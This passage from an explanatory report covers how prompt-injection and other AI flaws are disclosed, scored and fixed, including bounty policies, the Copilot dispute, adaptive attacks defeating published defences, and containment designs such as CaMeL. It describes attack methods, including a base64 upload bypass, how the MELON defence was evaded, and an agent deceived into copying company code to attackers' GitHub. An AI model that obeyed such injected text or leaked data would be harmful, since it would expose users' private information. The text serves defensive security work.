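- *Restrictive* vendors (103, or 39 per cent) either refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel.

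The last label is misleading. Only seven of the 103 companies had explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 had no channel at all, and a start-up that hasn't published a security contact has probably not taken a position on prompt injection.

The study also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents linked to these vendors, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably over-represents publicly visible harms and may miss others, such as a prompt injection that quietly copies someone's mail.

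### OpenAI's 50 per cent rule

The study's data end in August 2025, and some of the rules have changed since. At the time, OpenAI was one of the eight vendors with an unpaid channel for reporting AI problems. It argued in its policy that flaws in models were not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of harm even if they don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Its safety and security teams both review the reports and can pass them to each other. One category covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak private information or do something else harmful, which fits flaw B almost exactly. However, OpenAI requires this behaviour to be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time, so report B, with 14 leaks in 100 trials, would not qualify.

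A threshold like this reduces the vendor's work. If an attack succeeds half the time, an engineer who tries it four times has a 94 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it succeeds 14 per cent of the time, the engineer would need 16 tries for a 90 per cent chance.

But flaw B's message falls far short of OpenAI's threshold, even though sending it to 1,000 employees might leak mail from about 140 of them. The announcement also doesn't give a number of trials, and a short test can easily misjudge whether an attack meets the threshold.

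The 50 per cent rule applies only to attacks by third parties. For other harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI asks for evidence of "plausible and material harm" and sets no minimum rate. On a literal reading, OpenAI could accept a report that an agent deletes a user's files in 5 per cent of ordinary sessions, but not a report that a hostile email makes it delete them in 40 per cent of sessions.

OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope, although it sometimes runs private programmes for particular risks, such as biological ones. It may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This condition favours findings with an architectural part, because a tester can recommend restricting a tool that sends messages, but nobody can list discrete steps for removing a tendency from a model's weights.

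### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft judges a prompt injection mainly by its effect on other people. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, from 2023, stated that getting text into a model's prompt "is not in itself a vulnerability". Microsoft counted it as one only when the text greatly altered what the model did, for example by switching it to an entirely different task, and excluded cases where only the attacker saw the result.

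The current version puts more weight on the consequence. Microsoft now defines prompt injection as injecting instructions that cause unintended output with "a specific security impact". If the attack takes another user's data or performs privileged actions as that user, Microsoft rates it Critical when it requires no action by the victim and Important when it requires some action, such as clicking a link. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. Flaw B could receive either rating, depending on whether Microsoft treats asking for a summary as an action by the victim or as normal use of the assistant.

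Microsoft has also changed how it treats leaked system prompts. Its 2023 announcement listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, but its current classification excludes it. 0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, still includes system prompt extraction among its categories. According to the security firm TecnetOne, OWASP takes a position between the two, in which a leaked prompt matters if it contains sensitive data or if the product relies on it to enforce security. OWASP's position makes the most sense, because a leaked instruction to be concise, for example, does no harm.

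Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* bases its payments on these ratings. A vulnerability must be reproducible on the latest version, but the programme specifies no minimum success rate. The highest listed award for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, is $8,000. Improper access control can earn $20,000 and unsafe deserialisation $30,000. A submission that qualifies for several awards gets the largest, so a researcher could earn more by showing that a prompt injection also led to a result with a higher award.

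Microsoft's price differences are not typical of the industry. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same for AI vulnerabilities as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

The same finding can do very differently under OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules:

| Finding | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Microsoft's Copilot bounty |
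|---|---|---|
| One user can always open another's files | Belongs in OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty | Eligible |
| Hostile text leaks a victim's data in 60 of 100 trials | Eligible | Eligible |
| Hostile text leaks a victim's data in 14 of 100 trials | Below the minimum rate | Eligible if Microsoft considers it reproducible |
| A user extracts the system prompt | Possibly eligible as proprietary information | Excluded |
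| A jailbreak produces rude language | Excluded | Excluded |
| An agent does serious damage without an attacker | Eligible if the harm is plausible and material | Eligible only if it meets Microsoft's security criteria |

Microsoft has wide discretion over what its Copilot programme pays for. It may decline to pay for patterns of vulnerability for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Since the whole industry is looking for broad mitigations for prompt injection, a strict reading of this exclusion could rule out most reports of it.

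The programme also directs researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. A researcher who sees only the finished product may not know whether the model or Microsoft's software is responsible for a flaw, and both are responsible for flaw B. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on other firms' models either forward such reports or disclose which models they use and where to report problems with them.

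Microsoft has a separate procedure for reports of harmful content, which it classifies as in or out of scope for investigation without giving them a severity rating. A researcher can therefore report to Microsoft a jailbreak that reveals dangerous information, but the Copilot programme will not normally pay for it.

Microsoft (2026) said in May that it was not changing its bug bar, the criteria it uses to decide when a flaw needs a fix, even though people were finding more vulnerabilities and finding them faster.

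### Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic had different policies on jailbreaks when Piao and colleagues collected their data in 2025. Google's policy excluded jailbreaks, partly because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and partly because preventing them completely might be infeasible. Google's separate Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, which covered misuse of its products' features, assessed both the impact and the probability of a problem. A success rate fits more readily into a rating that includes probability than into one based on impact alone.

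Anthropic invited reports of any safety concerns about its Claude models and had extended its bounty to the safeguards around them. Piao and colleagues attribute this to the view that safeguards will improve with time and attention.

The two policies conflict less than they seem to. Google may be right that no one can prevent every jailbreak, but a company can still learn from a report that one method defeats its safeguards across many subjects. The panel at DEF CON tried to reward reports of this kind of systematic failure.

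### The dispute over Copilot

In January 2026 a disagreement between Microsoft and the security engineer John Russell became public. Russell had reported four problems in Copilot. Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the blog HackingPassion.

Two of the problems were direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed Copilot's system prompt. The third bypassed its restrictions on file uploads. Russell converted a file of a prohibited type to base64, which represents any file as plain text, and uploaded the text. He could then reconstruct the file inside the session. In the fourth, he ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

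BleepingComputer covered the dispute on 6 January. According to the Japanese site Mynavi News, which summarised the article, Microsoft gave several reasons why a report might be out of scope: the attack crosses no security boundary, it affects only the person who reported it, or it reveals only low-privilege information. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs. He concluded that the problem was Copilot's inadequate input checking, not a general limitation of language models.

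BleepingComputer concluded that the two sides defined a vulnerability differently. Researchers thought a risk was enough, while Microsoft required a clear breach of a boundary. Randomness had little to do with the dispute, since encoding a file in base64 gives the same text every time and Microsoft did not say that it had failed to reproduce the results.

Microsoft's position is reasonable for at least two of the findings. A user who gets a prohibited file into their own session has not gained access to anyone else's data. An isolated environment exists so that commands can run without affecting anything outside it, so running commands there is not an escape. Microsoft also has limited engineering time and many flaws to fix that do harm other customers.

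Applied without exception, though, the boundary test can miss the value of a finding as one step in a larger attack. The file trick would matter much more if another flaw let a stranger put files into a victim's session. Microsoft partly accepts this reasoning in its severity classification for Windows. When a vulnerability combines with "By-Design" behaviour to produce a more serious kind of vulnerability, Microsoft gives it the more serious rating. But that rule requires a vulnerability to begin with, so it would not help a researcher whose finding Microsoft had already rejected.

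The vendor also decides where the security boundaries are. BetaNews' *Microsoft publishes Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* reports that Microsoft has published criteria covering security boundaries, features and mitigations for Windows. Users of an AI assistant might reasonably expect a similar boundary between a stranger's document and the assistant's decisions. If the vendor has not promised one, an attack through such a document does not cross a security boundary, however much harm it causes.

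Some harm involves no obvious breach. TecnetOne reports that one expert in the debate described a Word document with hidden text that made Copilot behave erratically and crash. The attacker disrupted somebody else's session but obtained no data, and the Copilot bounty excludes denial-of-service attacks. The mail assistant that gives an employee false bank details presents a similar problem, because the employee was entitled to see everything in the summary.

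The researchers' position also needs exceptions. If every behaviour beyond the intended limits were a vulnerability, every jailbreak would count, even one that only made a chatbot swear at the person who asked it to, and so would every harmful request that a filter missed. Vendors would receive many reports they could not act on, and might take longer to reach those about problems that affected other people.

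Russell's comparison with Claude is evidence that a vendor could do better, but it can't establish that Copilot's behaviour is a vulnerability. Claude might reject the inputs because it has better checks, or because it has different tools and instructions. It might also reject them only some of the time, so a fair comparison would need repeated trials on both products.

A second Copilot attack caused no such dispute. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Varonis stole a user's name, location and details from their chat history after the user clicked a link. The attack continued even when the user closed the chat. Microsoft fixed it about a week after Russell's findings became public. The attack took private data from someone other than the attacker, so it met both Microsoft's definition of a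 vulnerability and the researchers'.

### CVE identifiers and versions that don't exist

A vendor's decision to pay a bounty for a flaw is separate from the decision to assign it a CVE identifier. Flaw B meets the CVE definition of a vulnerability, but the affected product is harder to describe.

A CVE record normally lists affected versions so customers can check whether they are running one. This works for flaw A, but for flaw B the assistant's version number may leave out the part that matters most.

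*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security firm Tenable, reports that GitHub's programming assistant could follow instructions hidden in a file's name. Tenable confirmed the flaw in version 0.28.0 of the assistant and also listed the editor and operating system versions and the model the assistant used, Claude Sonnet 4. It warned that the method did not succeed on every attempt and rated the flaw Medium.

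If GitHub connected the same version of the assistant to another model, the attack might succeed more or less often, but the version number would stay the same. A customer who checked only for version 0.28.0 would not notice the difference.

Hosted products may have no version that the customer can see. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that one Copilot flaw nevertheless received an identifier, CVE-2026-24301, and a severity score of 8.8. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. An identifier gives everyone a common name for such a flaw, and customers can use it to ask whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

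For a hosted service, the dates when the flaw existed would be more useful than a version number. The vendor can give an end date for an architectural flaw because it knows when it added the missing check. A behavioural flaw may have no end date. If retraining reduces flaw B's success rate from 14 per cent to 2 per cent, for example, the product is safer but still affected.

CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, classifies the mistakes that cause vulnerabilities. Someone could classify flaw B as a weakness in how the product builds its prompts, as in the record for GitLab's prompt injection, or as excessive permission for the send tool. Both categories describe something the developers built rather than the model's tendency to follow instructions from strangers. A category for that tendency would be accurate, but it would apply to almost every product that contains a language model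 and wouldn't help developers find a mistake in any of them.

### Where a success rate fits in a severity score

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. It belongs to FIRST, a non-profit association of security teams. The scorer answers questions about how an attack works and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability.

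Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, says in *Beyond CVSS* that CVSS suits many AI security findings but not safety problems that leave confidentiality, integrity and availability unaffected. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that affects none of these properties scores 0, even if it leads a chatbot to encourage a user to harm themselves.

Flaw B is easier to score. The attacker sends a message over the internet and needs no account, the employee has to ask for a summary, and the attack can expose highly confidential mail. The remaining question is the complexity of the attack, which in version 3.1 is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.

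| Complexity chosen for flaw B | CVSS 3.1 base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.5 | Medium |
| High | 5.3 | Medium |

If an attack succeeds 14 per cent of the time, a scorer could rate its complexity as high because the attacker can't control what the model does on a particular run. The scorer could also rate it as low, since the attacker can send another message with almost no effort. Either rating would probably be the same if the success rate were 5 or 25 per cent.

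Version 4.0 has a separate question about attack requirements, which covers race conditions and attacks that may need several attempts. This describes flaw B better, but the answer is still only yes or no.

This is a smaller defect than it seems, because CVSS base scores are meant to describe a flaw's severity, not how likely an attack is to succeed. A vendor could report the two separately, for example as a score of 6.5 and 14 leaks in 100 trials. Combining them into one number would hide whether a medium score meant a minor leak that happened often or a severe one that happened rarely.

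OWASP is developing a more specialised system, the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. OWASP describes it as a standard way to measure the security risks of AI systems, especially those built on large language models. Version 0.8 calculates an Agentic AI Risk Score and uses a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. OWASP applies the method to risks such as tool misuse, manipulation of an agent's memory and failures that spread from one agent to others.

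In principle, such a system could give different scores to the same injected message in an assistant that only reads mail and in an agent that can also send it. But scorers would have to make more judgements, and they already disagree under CVSS, as the two different scores for EchoLeak showed. Intigriti also lists several factors that make AI safety findings hard to score, including where the product is used and the difference between an elegant bypass and a severe outcome.

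### The case for a separate reporting system

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper with figures from June 2025, that attempts to adapt ordinary security reporting to AI are "doomed to fail".

Their main argument is that CVE and CWE record particular flaws in particular products, while the same kind of attack can work on almost any model. Another report that a language model can be manipulated therefore adds no new information. They would prefer to collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers actually exploit.

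They also expect far more incidents than the current system can handle. An attack on a model may work for one query and not another, so people could find a huge number of working examples without finding a new flaw. Ordinary disclosure often involves engineers, lawyers and communications staff, which is practical only when there are few cases.

The usual disclosure timetable causes another problem. A researcher who finds a software flaw normally gives the vendor a fixed period to repair it before publishing the details. If no reliable repair exists, customers may be just as exposed when the period ends. Bieringer and colleagues suggest collecting harmful inputs in "disclosure datasets" and releasing them in batches. Developers could use each batch to strengthen their models and would have time to add other protections before its release.

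Responsibility can also be hard to establish. A failure might come from bad training data, a reused model or the training code, and proving which one may be impossible. The consequences also depend on the product. A vision system that confuses red with green is much more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout. Bieringer and colleagues want reports to identify the exact model and data involved, and they propose an independent body to oversee the process.

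Some of Bieringer and colleagues' argument is persuasive, particularly the point about timetables. But they overstate the difference between AI and other software when they say that CVE and CWE refer to publicly available software whose flaws people can inspect. CVE identifiers also cover closed products such as Windows, and researchers regularly demonstrate flaws in such products without seeing the source code. Bieringer and colleagues suggest reproducing an AI flaw on a public model if the original is secret. This could confirm how an attack works, but customers still would not know whether the secret model was vulnerable or how often the attack would succeed against it.

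The claim that almost all models share the same weaknesses is also less helpful to someone choosing or running a product. Two mail assistants may both be open to prompt injection, but one might leak mail in 14 per cent of trials while the other cannot send mail at all. Piao and colleagues describe a simpler view, which they think most vendors hold, that a vendor should handle an attack that exposes private data under its existing policy, whether the attacker used SQL or a prompt.

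Batches make sense for jailbreak prompts, since a developer can learn more from a thousand examples than from one. They would be a poor way to handle flaw B, because the vendor can restrict the send tool as soon as it receives the report, and employees' mail would remain at risk while the report waited for the next batch. The ten reworded versions of the hostile message could still go into a dataset for the model's developer.

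## How is each kind of flaw fixed, and how is the fix checked?

The vendor can repair flaw A, the missing check on attachments, with a few lines of code that check that the person requesting a file owns it. An engineer then repeats the steps in report A. The second account should get a refusal, and the owner should still be able to download the file.

The refusal might have some other cause, such as an expired test account. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes an automated system for finding and patching flaws that guards against this with one more step. The proof of concept has to work on the original program, fail on the patched one, and work again when the system removes the patch. In a small trial, all 23 of the system's patches passed, and the median patch changed eight lines. The researchers took these results from the system's recorded output and did not rerun the programs.

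### Variants of a repaired flaw

*PoCo* (2025), a study of exploits for blockchain programs, points out that a correct patch must close every route to a flaw, whereas an exploit needs only one. Suppose the developer adds the check to the code that serves attachments, while separate code serves preview images of the same files. Report A's steps now fail, but anyone can still read other people's documents in preview.

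*P2Patch* (2026) measured how often automated repairs leave such a gap. Each time a patch passed its checks, another program attacked the patched software, looking for a different way to reach the same flaw. This program got past an accepted patch in 41 per cent of runs across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. The patches improved when they were revised using those bypasses, but some attacks still worked against the final versions.

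Human developers also write incomplete patches. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, studied zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix. At least nine of the zero-days from the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Stone thought more thorough patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days from that period.

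The same mistake can also appear in code written separately. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, report more than 17 variants of SQL injection in different database modules of LlamaIndex. They also found the same unsafe loading of model files in two training frameworks, LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, although the attacker's file reaches the loading function by a different path in each. Their tool takes a known flaw and searches related projects for equivalents. In a test on 20 projects, 24 of the 31 candidates it reported were real.

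An expert who reads a patch can usually tell whether it repairs the cause or only blocks the reported attack, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), but there are too many flaws for experts to review every patch. For flaw A, the reviewer would look for all the code that serves files. The developer could then move the ownership check into one function that all of that code must call.

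### Flaws that vendors can only partly patch

Flaw B is the assistant's tendency to obey hostile mail, and the reviewer has no equivalent code to look for in the model. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) conclude that many AI vulnerabilities can be only partly patched.

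The researchers divided generative AI systems into components and asked where weaknesses could arise in each, rather than starting from a list of attacks. They began with the training data and the step that splits text into tokens, then examined the model's internal layers and the interfaces through which people use it. They identified 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws. That number depends on where they drew the lines between classes, so it is a poor guide to how many flaws a product is likely to have.

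Alhajjar and colleagues judge training data to be the greatest overall risk, because poisoned data can affect every product later built on the model. They also identify the context window and document retrieval, where Flaw B's hostile message enters, as major points of exposure. They recommend managing such weaknesses as lasting risks, through safeguards in the surrounding system and continuous monitoring. They also call for tests that reflect "stochastic exploitation", meaning attacks that work on some runs and not others, and suggest simulations and large-scale tests of behaviour.

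NIST announced a mathematical proof of a similar conclusion, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of systems with a finite number of rules. It doesn't show how to find a prompt that works, and Vassilev says developers can still make such prompts hard to find. He also says that some prompt can potentially defeat any defensive infrastructure around an AI system. That seems too broad if it includes permissions, because no prompt can make a harness use a tool it doesn't have.

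Customers of commercial penetration testing leave many AI findings unrepaired. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests by the security firm Cobalt. Customers had resolved only 38 per cent of the high-risk findings in tests of AI and language-model applications, the lowest rate for any type of test, though up from 21 per cent a year earlier. The typical organisation resolves 86 per cent of its high-risk findings, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. The 38 per cent figure pools the findings from all AI tests, so a few customers with many unresolved findings could lower it without affecting the figure for the typical organisation.

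In Cobalt's announcement, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollman attributes the low fix rate largely to problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix. This is plausible, but the announcement doesn't divide the unresolved findings by cause, and some may be ordinary permission errors that customers have been slow to correct. Cobalt also has a commercial interest in the explanation, since the announcement recommends continuous penetration testing, which Cobalt sells. Cyentia analysed the data independently, but all of it came from Cobalt's customers.

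### Making the behaviour rarer

Developers can try to make attacks that exploit flaw B less likely to succeed. They can train the model further to give their instructions priority, have the harness mark outside text so that the model is less likely to treat it as a command, and use a filter to try to catch hostile messages before they reach the model. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

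He suggests thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. But he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he thinks developers should reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a message endlessly, and of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

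Filters can also make a product less useful. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defences on AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking tasks that CAISI also used. With GPT-4o, adding an injection detector reduced the share of user tasks completed during attacks from 61 to 32 per cent. Some tasks can't be completed with or without the detector, because the injected text replaces information the agent needs, such as the bill it is supposed to pay, so they don't explain the drop.

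### Measuring before and after

Suppose the developer retrains the mail assistant's model and the hostile message then fails once. Since it already failed on most runs, this is hardly any evidence of improvement. The vendor has to compare the old and new success rates, and it can work out in advance how many trials that takes:

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

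Here p₁ is the success rate before the change, p₂ is the rate after it, p̄ is their average, and n is the number of trials of each version. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to about 5 per cent of comparisons where nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which is its chance of detecting a real change of the stated size.

Detecting a fall from 20 to 5 per cent takes about 76 trials of each version. For flaw B, detecting a fall from 14 to 2 per cent would take about 80 trials of each version. Detecting a fall from 14 to 7 per cent would take about 300, even though halving the number of leaks is well worthwhile.

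The formula assumes independent trials, and 76 repeats of one message only measure the success rate of that message. The developer may have trained the new model on the very message in the report. A useful retest therefore also includes wordings the developer hasn't seen, and an adaptive attack, which the tester revises in response to the new defence. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

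| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The hostile message from report B | 14 leaks in 100 | 0 leaks in 100 |
| New wordings the developer has not seen | 12 leaks in 100 | 8 leaks in 100 |
| An attack developed against each version, with equal effort | 35 leaks in 100 | 31 leaks in 100 |
| Ordinary requests | 96 of 100 completed | 95 of 100 completed |

The model may have learned little more than to ignore one message, because the differences in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance. If the vendor looked only at the first row, it might conclude that the flaw was gone. The last row measures whether the assistant still works, since a model that ignored all incoming mail would leak nothing but be useless.

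The vendor should alternate between the two versions during the test, in case a filter or another part of the product changes before it ends. It also needs to use the same judge for both, or a change in the judge's errors could look like a change in the model.

### What happened when the attacks adapted

Testing a defence against old attacks can give misleading results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

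Nasr and colleagues used several methods to develop the attacks. In one, a language model proposed changes to the attack text, and a program tested them on the defended system and kept the most promising. In another, they trained a model to write attacks by rewarding it for texts that worked. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to defeat the defences by hand.

Three of the defences worked through the prompt. Two of these mainly targeted prompt injection. One marked parts of the text so that the model could tell which to trust, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these two, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The third targeted jailbreaks, and both adaptive attacks tried on it succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time.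 For one model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent under adaptive attack. Three of the four separate detectors failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time.

Two other defences relied on something the attacker supposedly didn't know. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as coming from injected text. An attack developed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew exactly how MELON worked could add text telling the model not to make the call during the summary run, which raised the success rate to 95 per cent.

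These percentages shouldn't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different tasks. They also gave their attackers ample computing power, and the attack on the detectors could see each detector's confidence score. Many real attackers would have less help. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can still be useful against unsophisticated attacks, but a vendor shouldn't expect a low success rate for old attacks to persist once someone studies its product.

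On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the people in the competition collectively succeeded in every case. A vendor that retests only with an automated attacker could therefore miss attacks that a determined person would find. A failed human attack doesn't prove that a defence is secure either, since someone else may succeed later.

All 12 defences were designed either to stop the model from obeying hostile text or to detect the attack, and none removed the agent's ability to do harm.

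### Containing flaw B

The company can apply containment without waiting for a better model, most simply by removing the send tool. Hostile mail may still make the model try to send a message, but the harness has no way to send it. Employees also have to send their own mail. A tester can check the fix by replacing the model with the worst-case script and having it request the tool. The script should also try other ways to send data out, such as an image link like the one in EchoLeak.

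If the assistant needs to send mail, the harness can restrict the recipients. After the model chooses an address, the harness checks it against an approved list, so nothing in a hostile message can change the check. A test script then tries unapproved addresses, including some written in unusual ways, and every attempt should fail.

A list of approved destinations can fail to protect data if attackers can also use one of those destinations. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Mandiant on an assistant that managed a company's code. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it access to their own GitHub account. Because the company had approved GitHub as a destination, the assistant was able to copy sensitive code to that account. Approving only the company's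 own GitHub account, rather than the whole site, would have stopped this.

A third option is to ask the employee before sending anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses an assistant that drafts replies to show that the protection depends on what the approval covers. If the approval allows whatever message comes next, hostile text can make the model send private data after the user approves a reply but before the reply goes out. That message uses up the approval, so the real reply is never sent. If the approval covers only the exact recipient and text, the harness refuses the substituted message.

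Even exact approval can leak a little information in Dongol's model. If the private data happens to match the approved reply, the injected request succeeds and the reply goes out one step early. An attacker who can time the messages learns whether they matched. This would seldom matter for ordinary mail, and an employee who approves messages without reading them is probably a bigger danger. The harness, rather than the model, also has to record the employee's click, because a model may treat an ambiguous reply as permission, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations.

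### Separating reading from acting

The fourth option is to separate the part of the assistant that reads strangers' mail from the part that acts. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't send mail from the employee's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either once it has opened the stranger's message.

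Dongol proved that a rule of this kind works under stated conditions, using software that checks each step of a proof. He compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same permissions but never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can't use it to learn anything about the user's data that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. Under this definition, an assistant can send its user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, if that is its job, but it can't add a password reset code because of an instruction in an email.

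The proof shows that an agent is secure in this sense if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the harness permanently withdraws every tool that injected text could call. If the harness waits until the agent has read both the hostile message and a secret, the model can send the secret before the harness withdraws the tools.

The result covers attackers who see the content and order of the agent's messages, and injections that trigger one tool call at a time. It also requires the system to settle its plan before reading anything untrusted. The mail assistant chooses its tool calls as it goes, so the company would have to redesign it before the proof applied. Dongol also points out that a harness that refused every request would pass, which is another reason to test usefulness separately.

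CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, makes this separation while letting the agent act on what it reads. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a colleague the total from the accountant's latest invoice. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, CaMeL uses two models:

1. A privileged model sees the employee's request but none of the mail. It writes a plan to find the accountant's latest message, extract the total and send it to the colleague.
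2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the total.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether its policies allow that data to go there.

Hostile text in the invoice can make the quarantined model return the wrong total, but it can't add a step to the plan or change the colleague's address, which comes from the employee's request.

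### How well CaMeL works

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Some people, including Nicholas Carlini, worked on both CaMeL and *The Attacker Moves Second*, so they had an interest in showing that the other kind of defence fails.

Later tests support the claim about security better than the one about usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, and in one category 138 of 141 attacks succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent's usefulness collapsed. The paper proposes a competing design, though, and CaMeL's usefulness may depend on the model and on how carefully someone writes the policies. The reruns do show that much of CaMeL's security comes from the policy checks and that having two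 models isn't enough without them.

One of the failures without policy checks shows why. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan that could carry out whatever the file said, with an instruction for each available tool. The attacker's text could then trigger any of those tools, even though the privileged model never read it.

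Designers also have to describe the format of each tool's output in full, because the privileged model plans how to use the output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that usefulness was poor without these descriptions, but treats writing them as a modest, one-time job. CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters in tests in *ToolFence* (2026), partly because its plans are longer than ordinary tool requests.

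*AutoDojo* (2026) has since tested CaMeL and other defences with newly generated attacks as well as AgentDojo's fixed ones. This is a better test than reusing the old attacks, but an attacker who studied one company's policies could still find a gap in them. A vendor that adopts CaMeL therefore has to test its policies like any other access rules, by trying forbidden combinations of data and destination.

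### What containment leaves

Containment turns part of a behavioural question into an architectural one. Before the company restricts the send tool, a tester needs hundreds of runs to estimate how often private mail reaches a stranger. Afterwards, the tester can use the worst-case script to request every forbidden action, and an engineer can block any that succeed. Testers still need to try variants, because a harness may check the address in the "To" field but not the one in "Bcc".

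The script can't test whether the mail assistant's summaries are true. Even with the models separated, the assistant can still give the employee false bank details. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a related example, in which a quarantined model drafts a reply that the main model never reads. Hostile text can still alter the draft, perhaps by hiding private data in it or adding instructions aimed at a co-worker's assistant. To test for these problems, the vendor has to go back to running the real model repeatedly and measuring how often it goes wrong.

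Users sometimes authorise harmful actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes the only two attacks counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the agent quoted a hotel review and the automatic judge mistook the quotation for a successful attack. In the other, the agent followed payment instructions in a document, which CaMeL's designers considered outside its scope. If an employee tells the assistant to follow an invoice's payment instructions, a harness that tracks data correctly may still pay a fraudulent invoice. The company could set a maximum payment or require approval for new bank accounts, but it would have to decide on those rules itself.

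Usage limits can help even when no one is attacking the system. Help Net Security also reports that an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive requests in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. A spending cap would have stopped the agent, whatever caused the loop.

Containing the assistant also lets the company watch for the behaviour it couldn't remove. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. If the mail assistant can send only to approved addresses, each refused request to write to another address may mean that the model has obeyed hostile mail. The company can investigate the message that caused the request while the private mail is still in the employee's mailbox.
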